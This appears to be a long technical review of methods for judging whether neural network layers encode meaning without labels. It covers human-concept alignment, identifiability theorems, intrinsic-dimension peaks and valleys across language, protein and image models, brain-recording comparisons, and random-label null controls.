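If a layer is fitted to human judgements before it is scored, the score describes the fitted layer rather than the original one. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that image models with quite different similarity patterns became much more alike after a linear fit to odd-one-out judgements. Anyone studying how a network already arranges its inputs should therefore compare the unfitted layer with human judgements.

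### Useful features that people cannot name

A network might rely on a real regularity that people have no concept for. A layer that is very good at its task would then score low in comparisons with human concepts.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could understand sparse autoencoder features from the last layers of six image models. They analysed responses from 377 people, who saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a supervised Vision Transformer scored 86. Four newer models of the same size, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, scored between 71 and 80, although they classified ImageNet photographs more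 accurately.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have "superhuman" features, which are effective but hard for people to understand. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that many of the difficult features were just diffuse. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored much higher on interpretability, with a correlation of 0.91. The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out.

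Those who prefer human concepts can accept that some useful features are ones nobody can understand. By their definition, those features aren't meaningful, so a low score is correct. They can also cite the gains that Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained as evidence that human concepts are more than a matter of taste. But people chose the categories in those tests, such as bird species and scene types, so it isn't surprising that a more human arrangement helped. The gains don't show that it would help in a field whose useful categories nobody has named yet.

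## The argument that activations alone cannot establish meaning

Concept datasets and human judgements add information that isn't in the network. A sceptic would say that some outside information is necessary, because a layer's activations alone don't establish what their arrangement is about.

### Swapping inputs

Suppose a layer places 1,000 photographs at 1,000 points. If a dog and a truck exchange positions, the set of points is the same as before, so any score that depends only on this set is also the same. There are about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to assign the photographs to the points. A few of them group the photographs by content and nearly all of them mix everything up, but they all have the same score. (Even the four sentences about animals and vehicles can fill their positions in 24 ways, and only eight of these keep the two topics apart.)

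Most of these assignments would be very hard for a network to compute. But the sceptic needs only one alternative that networks learn easily, such as grouping photographs by brightness or sentences by length.

| Criterion | What it uses besides the points | Can a swap change the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, effective rank, spectral entropy | Nothing | No |
| Number and sharpness of clusters or density peaks | Nothing | No |
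| Mutual information between input and layer | Which input produced which point | No |
| Agreement between representations | Pairs such as translations or captions | Yes, unless both representations make the same swap |
| Alignment with human concepts | Marked concepts or human judgements | Yes, unless the swapped inputs count as alike |

The argument does not apply to density peaks once a person looks at the photographs in each peak, because the person knows what they show. It still partly applies to agreement between representations, because translations and captions can share more than the content a researcher cares about.

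### A theorem about hidden factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for the training of networks. They assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate each image. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. The theorem states that, for two or more factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing their joint distribution. The proof constructs such a mixture:

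1. Replace each factor's value with its rank in that factor's distribution, from 0 to 1. The median becomes 0.5, for example.
2. Stretch these ranks so that each factor follows a standard bell curve. Because the factors are independent, the cloud of their values is now perfectly round.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new coordinate depends on every old one. A round cloud has the same distribution after any rotation.
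4. Undo the stretching and the ranking.

With two factors, size *s* and brightness *b*, step 3 could produce the coordinates (*s* + *b*)/√2 and (*s* − *b*)/√2. A process that started from these coordinates and converted them back into size and brightness would generate the same images with the same frequencies. A method that receives only the images therefore can't determine which pair of factors is real, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other.

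Disentanglement is a stricter standard than placing similar inputs near each other. The rotation in this example mixes the coordinates but keeps neighbours in the round cloud together. Other rearrangements also preserve the distribution but separate neighbours. For example, if every point turns around the centre by an angle that grows steeply with its distance from the centre, two points that were close together can end up on opposite sides.

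Locatello and colleagues argue that learning without labels needs assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is hopeless. Training has to favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions have to match the real factors.

### Choosing among 12,600 networks

To see how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstruct the image from them. A penalty pushes the numbers towards independent bell curves. They trained 12,600 networks, covering every combination of six versions of the method, six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven collections of simple images with known factors. They scored the networks with six measures of disentanglement, all of which need labels.

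The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Because of this randomness, a run with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings.

Someone without labels would therefore need a way to recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues tried several label-free scores, including reconstruction error and the dependence between coordinates, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also used labels to choose settings on one dataset, then applied those settings to another. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds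 that measures using labels are based on systematically different definitions of disentanglement.

### Agreement between training runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, found a label-free score that did work, including on some of the same trained networks. Their idea was that disentangled representations are all alike, while representations can be entangled in many different ways. If so, a network that has found the real factors should resemble other networks trained from different starting points.

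The method compares the coordinates of two networks over the same images. The score is high if each informative coordinate in one network matches exactly one in the other, whatever their order or sign. A network's final score is the median of its scores against other networks.

Duan and colleagues found that the label-free score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.54 with four labelled measures when they compared networks with the same settings, and 0.60 across settings. The labelled measures had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so the label-free score did nearly as well as could be expected.

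This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method relies on an assumption about the model. According to earlier work that Duan and colleagues cite, details of the usual design of variational autoencoders bias them towards particular axes, which separate factors by how much each one changes the image. Without this bias, different runs could produce different rotations even if they all captured the same content.

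The method can't identify a single good network among many bad ones, and it often favours networks that leave out some of the factors. It requires many training runs, which would be too expensive for a large language model. It also can't detect a mistake that every run makes, because the runs would still agree.

### Consistent and correct representations

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training always produces the same one, apart from a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the real factors behind the data. Agreement between training runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability.

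For the last hidden layer of many networks, there is a fairly simple proof of consistency, which *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives in general form. Suppose a network computes the probability of an output *y* from the product *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) is the hidden representation of the input and *g*(*y*) is a list of weights for that output. For any two outputs,

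ln *p*(*y*|*x*) − ln *p*(*y*₀|*x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

If two networks give the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same in both. When there are enough outputs and inputs, and they differ enough, one network's representation must be a fixed linear transformation of the other's. *All or None* (2024) explains this condition as requiring both the representations and the output weights to span the whole representation space.

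Such a transformation can change nearest neighbours, clusters and effective rank, but not what an unrestricted linear probe can read. The theorem therefore supports linear probes better than it supports most label-free measures. It also requires exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines outputs that are only nearly equal. Nelson and colleagues summarise it as showing that a small difference between output probabilities, by the usual measure, doesn't guarantee similar representations.

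Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to intermediate layers. They show that two perfectly trained networks have the same representation in these layers up to a rotation, a reflection, a shift and some error. The bound on the error is proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²), where 1 + *L* limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. This factor is 0.14 for *L* = 0.01 and 1.73 for *L* = 1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as *L* grows. *L* is also hard to measure in a real network. In four pairs of separately trained models, the average error after the best alignment of this kind was between 10% and 21% of the diameter of the point cloud.

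Showing that a representation is correct requires assumptions about the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that, under such assumptions, training on almost any classification task recovers the factors that generated the data, up to a linear transformation. Nelson and colleagues instead assume that the factors are independent and don't follow bell curves, and that the process generating the data roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black image satisfies the last condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

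These assumptions rule out the mixture in Locatello's proof. Two independent factors that are evenly spread fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the coordinates are no longer independent, so a researcher can find the original axes by looking for independent coordinates. The stretching in step 2 would hide the difference, but it distorts distances too much for these assumptions to hold.

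Nelson and colleagues tried this search for independent axes on a large model of microscope images of cells, in which differences between laboratory batches can obscure biological effects. They trained a classifier to recognise cells in which an experiment had targeted the gene MTOR, then tested it on batches it had not seen. It scored 0.705 with these axes and 0.679 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The gain is small, but it suggests that the assumptions can be useful even when nobody can verify them.

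### Large and small features

Even if a layer's most visible structure is meaningful, the network may depend just as much on structure that is hard to see. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

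*Representation biases*, the follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two clean clusters, which differed only in the easy feature. With only these two directions kept, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature required at least four directions.

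This is partly because networks learn easy features earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. But the bias does not always favour easy features. In one type of image network, shape took up more variance than colour, even though the network learned colour faster.

Any measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance, as CKA and most versions of effective rank do, can understate features that account for little of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks that computed hard features could score as less alike under RSA than either did when compared with a network that computed only easy ones. Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because their training rewards reconstructing the largest part of the activations.

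Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results look meaningless to anyone without the key, even though the calculation uses all of them. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason not to expect anything like it in a trained network.

### The same output from different layers

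Sensible behaviour does not establish that a hidden layer is meaningful, because outputs do not determine hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal*. In a network with two linear layers, the hidden representation is *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ can move the hidden points a long way, but it leaves the output unchanged because *Q*⁻¹ undoes *Q*.

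Braun and colleagues then made a similar change to a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits. They adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

They made this network on purpose, but ordinary training can also produce very different layers behind the same output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same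 skull.

The bred and trained networks produce practically identical pictures of a skull. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network but only at the output of the trained one. The bred network has separate neurons for parts such as the eyes and mouth, while the trained network's hidden layers look like a disordered patchwork. Changing certain single weights in the bred network makes the mouth taller or closes one eye, but such changes in the trained network distort the skull in ways that make no visual sense.

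Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked at the directions of greatest variance rather than single neurons, and when they changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the trained network contains the same orderly features along directions that single neurons don't show. They acknowledge that these are toy networks, and they only hypothesize that large models may have similar defects. Outputting three colour values also constrains a network's hidden layers much less than predicting the next word from thousands of possibilities does.

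The skulls support the sceptic by showing that a good output is weak evidence of an orderly layer. But they also count against the sceptic, because the activations revealed a difference that was not visible in the outputs, and that difference had consequences when the weights changed.

### Testing use by changing activations

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activations along it. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from a representation *h*, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* and run the later layers on the result. To alter a feature, they take the average representation of inputs with the feature, subtract the average for inputs without it, and add a multiple of the difference to *h*.

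Lampinen and colleagues did the latter with their easy and hard features. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature for every input and did not change its answers about the hard one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction did the same for the hard feature, and a smaller change was enough. The network therefore used both directions, despite the tenfold difference in variance.

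A test like this can still mislead in several ways:

- Researchers can only test directions they have already found, often with methods that favour large variance. They could confirm that the network uses the easy feature and never discover the hard one.
- A strong change can overwhelm other mechanisms that contribute to the same output. The researcher may then believe that the chosen direction is the only cause, an error that Lampinen and colleagues call causal preemption.
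- Removing one of several copies may have no effect. Doimo found that the last hidden layers of very wide image classifiers contain groups of neurons that carry the same information, apart from independent noise. A network may use such a group even if it can do without it.
- A change in the output shows that the direction matters but not what it represents. A direction that turns "ship" into "car" may still encode water.

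The test also needs an output that would show the effect. For a self-supervised network, the only such output may be its prediction on the training task, such as filling in a hidden patch, and a direction that matters for later uses could have little effect on that prediction.

### What training makes likely

The best reply to the sceptic is that training doesn't arrive at random at one of the arrangements that would give the same score or output. Braun and colleagues found one reason in their linear networks. Robustness to small random errors in the weights ruled out arbitrary hidden layers, but good performance on new data and robustness to input noise did not. An error in the second layer's weights does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in the first layer's weights does more damage when the second layer's weights are large. The most robust solutions keep both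 the activations and the second layer's weights small, which rules out irrelevant structure.

In these solutions, the training data completely determine how similar any two hidden representations are. In a task about a hierarchy of items, items close together in the hierarchy had similar representations. Common training methods that favour small weights may push real networks towards solutions like these, but Braun and colleagues warn that not all training methods do so. Lampinen and colleagues point out that networks may also resemble each other mainly because the easiest features dominate all of them.

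If training does tend to produce meaningful arrangements, a score can be good evidence without being proof. Suppose a quarter of the layers in a family of networks are semantic, and a score is high in 80% of those layers and 20% of the others. A high score then raises the probability that a layer is semantic from 25% to 57%. The swapping argument doesn't affect this calculation, because it concerns which arrangements are possible, not how often training produces them.

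But measuring those percentages requires layers whose content is already known, usually from labels. The percentages may also differ between networks. Density peaks matched ImageNet categories well in ResNet152 but not at all in Image GPT. A researcher in a field without labels has to assume that percentages measured elsewhere still apply, and Locatello and colleagues' attempt to carry settings from one image collection to another shows how weak that assumption can be.

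## Does meaning lower or raise the dimension of a layer?

A score can mean different things in different networks, and this is a particular problem for intrinsic dimension (ID). Valeriani and colleagues recommend layers where the ID has fallen to a relative minimum, while Cheng and colleagues associate abstraction with layers where it peaks. The two papers share two authors, Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio, and use closely related estimators (TwoNN and Gride).

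### A valley in protein and image models

Besides Image GPT, Valeriani and colleagues studied ESM-2, a family of transformers trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They averaged each protein's token vectors to get one point per protein. In the first third of the network, the ID rose to about 20 in the smallest model, 25 in the middle one and 32 in the largest. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again towards the output.

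The test for where meaning appears used remote homologues, which are proteins with a common ancestor and similar structures but very different sequences. It measured neighbourhood overlap for 10,256 proteins from 288 groups, leaving out close relatives. The overlap grew smoothly across the peak in dimension, reached about 0.8 in the low plateau, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Similar sequences can't explain this result, so it is strong evidence that the plateau encodes meaning. In Image GPT, categories were also easiest to find near the dip in dimension.

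Valeriani and colleagues have much less evidence from language, and they describe this work as preliminary. In GPT-2 XL, the intrinsic dimension had no second peak like the one in Image GPT. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it had three peaks and two minima, and sentences with neighbouring representations were most likely to share a sentiment at the first minimum.

### A peak in language models

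Cheng and colleagues studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections (books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile) and split each 50,000 into five sets of 10,000. They represented each sequence by the vector of its last token.

The ID peaked in all five models. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak followed near the output, lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

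The peak depends on both training and coherent text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the ID stayed low throughout the network. Untrained models had no peak, and Pythia's grew during training.

The information that probes could read changed at about the same depth. Accuracy for sentence length fell from around the start of the peak, and accuracy for the presence of particular words fell as the ID rose, though it often recovered later. Three other probes tested whether a sentence was well formed, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. Their accuracy generally levelled off within the peak, and so did the accuracy of classifiers for toxic comments and film review sentiment. The peak and these changes all came later in OPT, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the link between them.

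The models also resembled each other most consistently at their peaks, where the information imbalance between them was often below 0.1. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest IDs, predicted neighbours in other models better than the other way round.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the peaks with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Surprisal had a Spearman correlation of −0.46 with the height of the peak (p = 0.09) and 0.65 with the depth at which the peak began (p = 0.01). Lower surprisal means better prediction, so models whose peaks began earlier tended to predict better.

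Each of these correlations is based on only 15 points, one for each model on each text collection, and the three points from one model are not independent. If the choice of collection made no difference, there would effectively be five points, and a correlation of about 0.65 would have a p-value above 0.2. The result for onset is suggestive, and the one for height is weak even if all 15 points are treated as independent.

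A more important limitation is that probe accuracy stayed high after the peak. The probes show where syntax and meaning first become easy to read, but they give little reason to prefer the layers at the peak to those in the valley that follows.

### Evidence from brain recordings

Layers can be tested against brain recordings, and the score usually rises and then falls across the layers. Researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to stories, give the same stories to a model, and fit a linear map from one layer's vectors to the recordings. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on data not used to fit the map.

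In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tested six language models and three speech models. The brain data came from three people who had listened to about 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on the surface of the brain. They measured ID on separate text and audio, so it described the layer's general behaviour rather than its response to these stories.

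In seven of the nine models, the correlation across layers between ID and the fMRI score was between 0.82 and 0.97. It was 0.33 in the smallest Pythia model and −0.14 in the smaller version of WavLM, a speech model, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The layer with the highest ID was usually the one with the highest fMRI score or next to it. Next-word prediction couldn't explain this pattern in the language models, because it kept improving up to the last layer.

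Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also fine-tuned the smaller WavLM on the fMRI recordings. This improved its predictions of brain activity and raised its ID and the amount of semantic information a probe could read. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment used one model and changed the ID only indirectly. Fine-tuning on recordings matched with the wrong audio would show whether the increases depend on the content of the recordings.

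High ID alone was not enough to predict brain activity. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello gave each word a random vector and passed it through random functions, which produced features with an ID above 150 but no learned knowledge of language. The features' correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower ID. The researchers conclude that high ID is probably a symptom of rich linguistic content, not the reason for a good match with the brain. High ID can still help to locate a semantic layer, provided the comparison is between layers of a trained network.

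*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić et al., 2026) found the best layers slightly later. The study used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at 906 photographs and represented each photograph by a caption. In two text embedding models, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, the layers immediately after the last phase of high ID best predicted activity in high-level visual areas. The same layers also best matched the participants' own judgements of how similar the photographs were. This result lies between the two positions, since ID has already begun to fall in those layers.

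### Lower dimension during reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that the ID fell in the middle layers, rather than peaking, as models solved school mathematics problems. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B and reported the same general pattern in four other models.

They also gave the models sequences that followed the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" (both ABBA). In the middle layers, CKA between the two vocabularies rose. A probe trained to recognise patterns in one vocabulary also worked better on the other, while individual words became harder to identify. This is good evidence of abstraction, because the vocabularies had no words in common.

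The link between this abstraction and low ID is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues measured them on different inputs. They computed ID from 50 mathematics problems, using up to 30 generated tokens from each answer, and CKA scores from the artificial sequences. The two curves could change at similar depths for separate reasons. Successive tokens of one answer also share a context, so the point cloud used to measure ID is quite different from the thousands of unrelated sequences that Cheng and colleagues used.

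### Probes and nearest neighbours

Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may partly explain why their results conflict with those of Valeriani and colleagues. Cheng's group used the last token and trained probes, while Valeriani's group averaged the tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

Both findings could be true of the same network, because a probe can use a single coordinate while the distances that determine neighbours depend on all of them. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for topic, with animals at 0 and vehicles at 3, and 40 independent coordinates for tense, tone and other properties, each with a variance of 1. A probe can read the topic perfectly from the first coordinate. But the squared distance between two sentences averages 80 if they share a topic and 89 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 18. Many of a sentence's nearest neighbours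 will therefore have a different topic. If the next layer drops most of the 40 coordinates, the ID falls and the neighbours improve, but the probe does no better.

On this account, language models first build a detailed representation from which many properties can be read. Topic dominates the distances only after some of that detail is gone. This fits the findings that probe accuracy levels off within the peak and that neighbourhood overlap is higher in the valley.

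The results of Bavaresco and colleagues fit less well with the idea that comparing distances requires a lower ID than using linear maps. In Qwen3 Embedding, linear maps worked best at layers 26 to 29, while distances between captions best matched the activity of face- and body-selective brain areas at layer 24. If the idea were right, distances should have matched best at a later layer than linear maps. They did for place-selective areas, at layer 31, so the brain area also matters.

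The effect of averaging is less clear. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging the tokens of small photographs lowered the ID without changing the general shape of its curve. Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain Image GPT's valley, but the result may not carry over to language. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results with 128-token sequences in two models, but they used only the last token, so they didn't test averaging.

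### Tokens within a text and across texts

Zhang and colleagues' cloud also differed because it contained many tokens from each answer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied the extreme case, in which every point is a token from one text. They computed a separate ID for each of 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens.

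Shuffling the tokens raised the peak, and more thorough shuffling raised it further. Replacing just 10% of the words with random ones also raised the ID. In a simplified version of Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the researchers then took one sequence from each text and made a cloud of the last tokens. Shuffling lowered the peak in this cloud. The same texts can therefore give opposite results depending on which tokens form the cloud.

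Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In their main discussion, they say that last tokens from different texts have a high intrinsic dimension (ID) because they share little content. In an appendix, they say that shuffled last tokens have a lower ID because they share even less.

A simpler explanation is that context makes the tokens of one coherent text more alike and the last tokens of different texts more distinct. Tokens in an article about elephants all carry some information about elephants, so they vary in fewer ways. Last tokens from articles about elephants, tax law and football carry different information, so they vary in more ways. Shuffling weakens both effects. If this is right, meaning lowers the dimension within a text and raises it across texts, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

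The relation between ID and surprisal also changes with the cloud and the estimator. Viswanathan and colleagues compare results for OPT-6.7B with Cheng and colleagues' result for five models:

| Points in each cloud | Compared across | Estimator | Spearman correlation with surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many texts | Text collections | Expected simplex skewness | 0.51 |
| Last tokens of many texts | Text collections | TwoNN | 0.13 |
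| Last tokens of many texts | Models and text collections | Gride, larger neighbourhoods | −0.46 |
| Tokens of one text | Texts | TwoNN | 0.69 |
| Tokens of one text | Texts | Gride, larger neighbourhoods | 0.73 |

Expected simplex skewness estimates dimension from the shapes that a point's neighbours form. The rows also compare different things, so the estimator alone can't explain the change of sign. A positive correlation across texts shows that harder texts have higher IDs in one model, while a negative correlation across models would show that better models have higher IDs.

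This distinction may help explain Zhang and colleagues' low ID, but it can't explain the original conflict, because Valeriani and colleagues used one point per input, as did Cheng and colleagues.

### The type of data and the type of dimension

The type of data may contribute to the conflict, but the results don't divide neatly along that line. The best evidence for the valley comes from images and proteins, and the best evidence for the peak comes from text. However, the preliminary result for Llama 2 places sentiment in a valley, and the results for speech models in the brain study mostly favour high ID.

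Another possibility is that some studies measure curved dimensions and others linear ones. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared Gride with two linear measures. One counts the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*. They correlated each measure with how well the layers predicted fMRI activity:

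| Model | Gride | Directions for 99% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| OPT-13B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.05 |

The measures mostly agree, but the participation ratio fails completely for Pythia, perhaps because a few dominant directions hide changes in the rest. In the later brain study, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also got weaker results with linear measures. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports a local ID of about 20 to 25 during reasoning in every domain and model size it examined, while global dimension varied widely. A study that uses a linear or global measure may therefore reach a different conclusion about the same layers. This difference between measures doesn't explain the original conflict, because both sides used neighbour-based estimators of curved dimension.

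### The effect of last words

When each point is the last token of a text, the ID can also depend on how many different words the texts end with. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) showed this in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* by comparing nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher ID in nearly every layer when there were more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher ID when there were 25 words of each type and 400 contexts per word.

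The reason is that vectors for the same word tend to cluster together. Suppose a cloud has *N* points, divided equally among *n* last words, so each word has *m* = *N*/*n* points. If Gride uses neighbours *k*/2 and *k*, there are three cases:

- If *k* is smaller than *m*, both neighbours can be examples of the same word. The ID then describes how that word varies with context.
- If *k*/2 is at least *m*, both neighbours must be examples of other words. The ID then describes how words differ from each other.
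- Between these cases, the estimate mixes the two kinds of variation.

The change begins at *n* = *N*/*k*, which is about 78 words for 10,000 points and *k* = 128. Osman and colleagues confirmed this prediction in eight models without fitting any parameters.

Cheng and colleagues' main peak passes this test, because a peak in the central layers appeared at all scales and with both few and many last words. A sharp second peak in the later layers is more suspect. Osman and colleagues saw one when the number of last words was near the transition. They attribute it to the weaker clustering of identical words in those layers, which lets the estimate shift from measuring one kind of variation to measuring the other.

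This is a problem for anyone who looks for a relative minimum in a language model, since a false second peak creates a false valley before it. It doesn't affect Valeriani and colleagues' results on proteins and images, because they averaged the tokens. A difference in the variety of last words also doesn't explain why shuffled text has a low ID, because shuffling leaves the overall frequency of words unchanged. But shuffling could still make identical last words cluster more tightly, so the result needs checking at several scales.

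Schulte and Rügamer's broader objection to ID estimates applies to both the peak and the valley.

### A comparison that could settle the conflict

The most useful experiment would vary pooling and the test of meaning separately, using the same texts in the same language model:

1. Choose texts with known topics and a model whose ID has a clear valley after its first peak. Make the topics hard enough to distinguish that probe accuracy doesn't reach its maximum too easily.
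2. At every layer, build one cloud from the last tokens and another from averages of all the tokens except the first, whose vector can be enormous. Give every topic the same mix of last words.
3. Measure the ID of both clouds at several scales.
4. On both clouds, train a linear probe for topic and compute neighbourhood overlap with the same topic labels.

If the probe does best at the peak and neighbourhood overlap is highest in the valley, whether the cloud is built from last tokens or averages, then the two groups have measured different aspects of the same process. If the best layer changes with that choice, pooling is the more likely cause of their disagreement. If the probe and neighbourhood overlap both give their best results in the same phase for both clouds, the models or the data probably explain the disagreement. Repeating the experiment with an image model would help to show which.

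For now, the layers just after the first peak in ID are a sensible choice for someone without labels. Cheng and colleagues' probes are still accurate there, and Valeriani and colleagues found the best neighbours after the ID had fallen.

The experiment would show where meaning is easiest to read, but not whether a network needs a high-dimensional phase to produce it. Cheng and colleagues propose testing this by removing layers and restricting their dimension. If a model whose peak dimension was restricted still developed equally good semantic representations in its later layers, the expansion would be a common by-product of language processing rather than a necessary step.

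## Do the scores fall when there is no meaning to find?

Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) that did not appear in untrained models or with shuffled text. If it had, the peak would be much weaker evidence of abstraction. In a null control like this, the researcher removes learning or meaning, repeats the measurement and checks whether the score drops. If a score is high in 80% of semantic layers and also in 80% of layers with no meaning to find, a high score does not raise the probability that a layer is semantic.

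The two main ways to build such a control are to leave the network untrained or to train it on random labels. A network trained on random labels still learns something, but the labels give it no information about what the inputs mean.

### Networks that memorise random labels

For the first control, a researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so one ship may be labeled a dog and another a truck. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that the shuffle must let some images keep their correct label by chance. If every label were wrong, the label "dog" would mean that the image doesn't show a dog, and the network could learn something about dogs from that label.

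When the labels are properly shuffled, the images contain no information about them, so the network has to memorise the labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which deep networks did this even for ImageNet, without much more training time than usual.

The small network that Ansuini and colleagues trained on shuffled digit labels made no errors on its training images. Its intrinsic dimension (ID) rose through the second half of the network instead of falling, almost to the maximum that the ten output units allow. They suggest that such a rise could reveal training on inconsistent labels without a test on new images. Low ID in the last layers therefore passes this control, although the evidence comes from only one small network and one digit dataset.

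### Tight clusters of unrelated images

Cluster tightness fails the same control. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that neural collapse, with its single point for each label and even spacing between points, also happens when every image in CIFAR-10 has a random label. The measure of collapse was

(1/*K*) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where *K* is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance of the points around the average for their own label, Σ_B is the covariance of those averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. It is zero when all points with the same label coincide. Wider networks made fewer training errors and came closer to collapse.

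A theorem in the same paper explains why. It assumes that training can put each image's point *h*ᵢ anywhere in the last hidden layer. Training then minimises the average error of *Wh*ᵢ + *b* in predicting the label *y*ᵢ, plus penalties on the size of *W*, *b* and the points. The images do not appear in this problem. If the labels are equally common and the layer has at least as many coordinates as there are labels, every best solution is collapsed. A network flexible enough to place the points almost anywhere should therefore collapse whether or not the labels mean anything.

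A score that rewards tight, well-separated clusters would be close to its maximum in such a layer, even though each cluster would mix dogs, ships and trucks. The adjusted Rand index would be 1 against the random labels and about 0 against the true categories.

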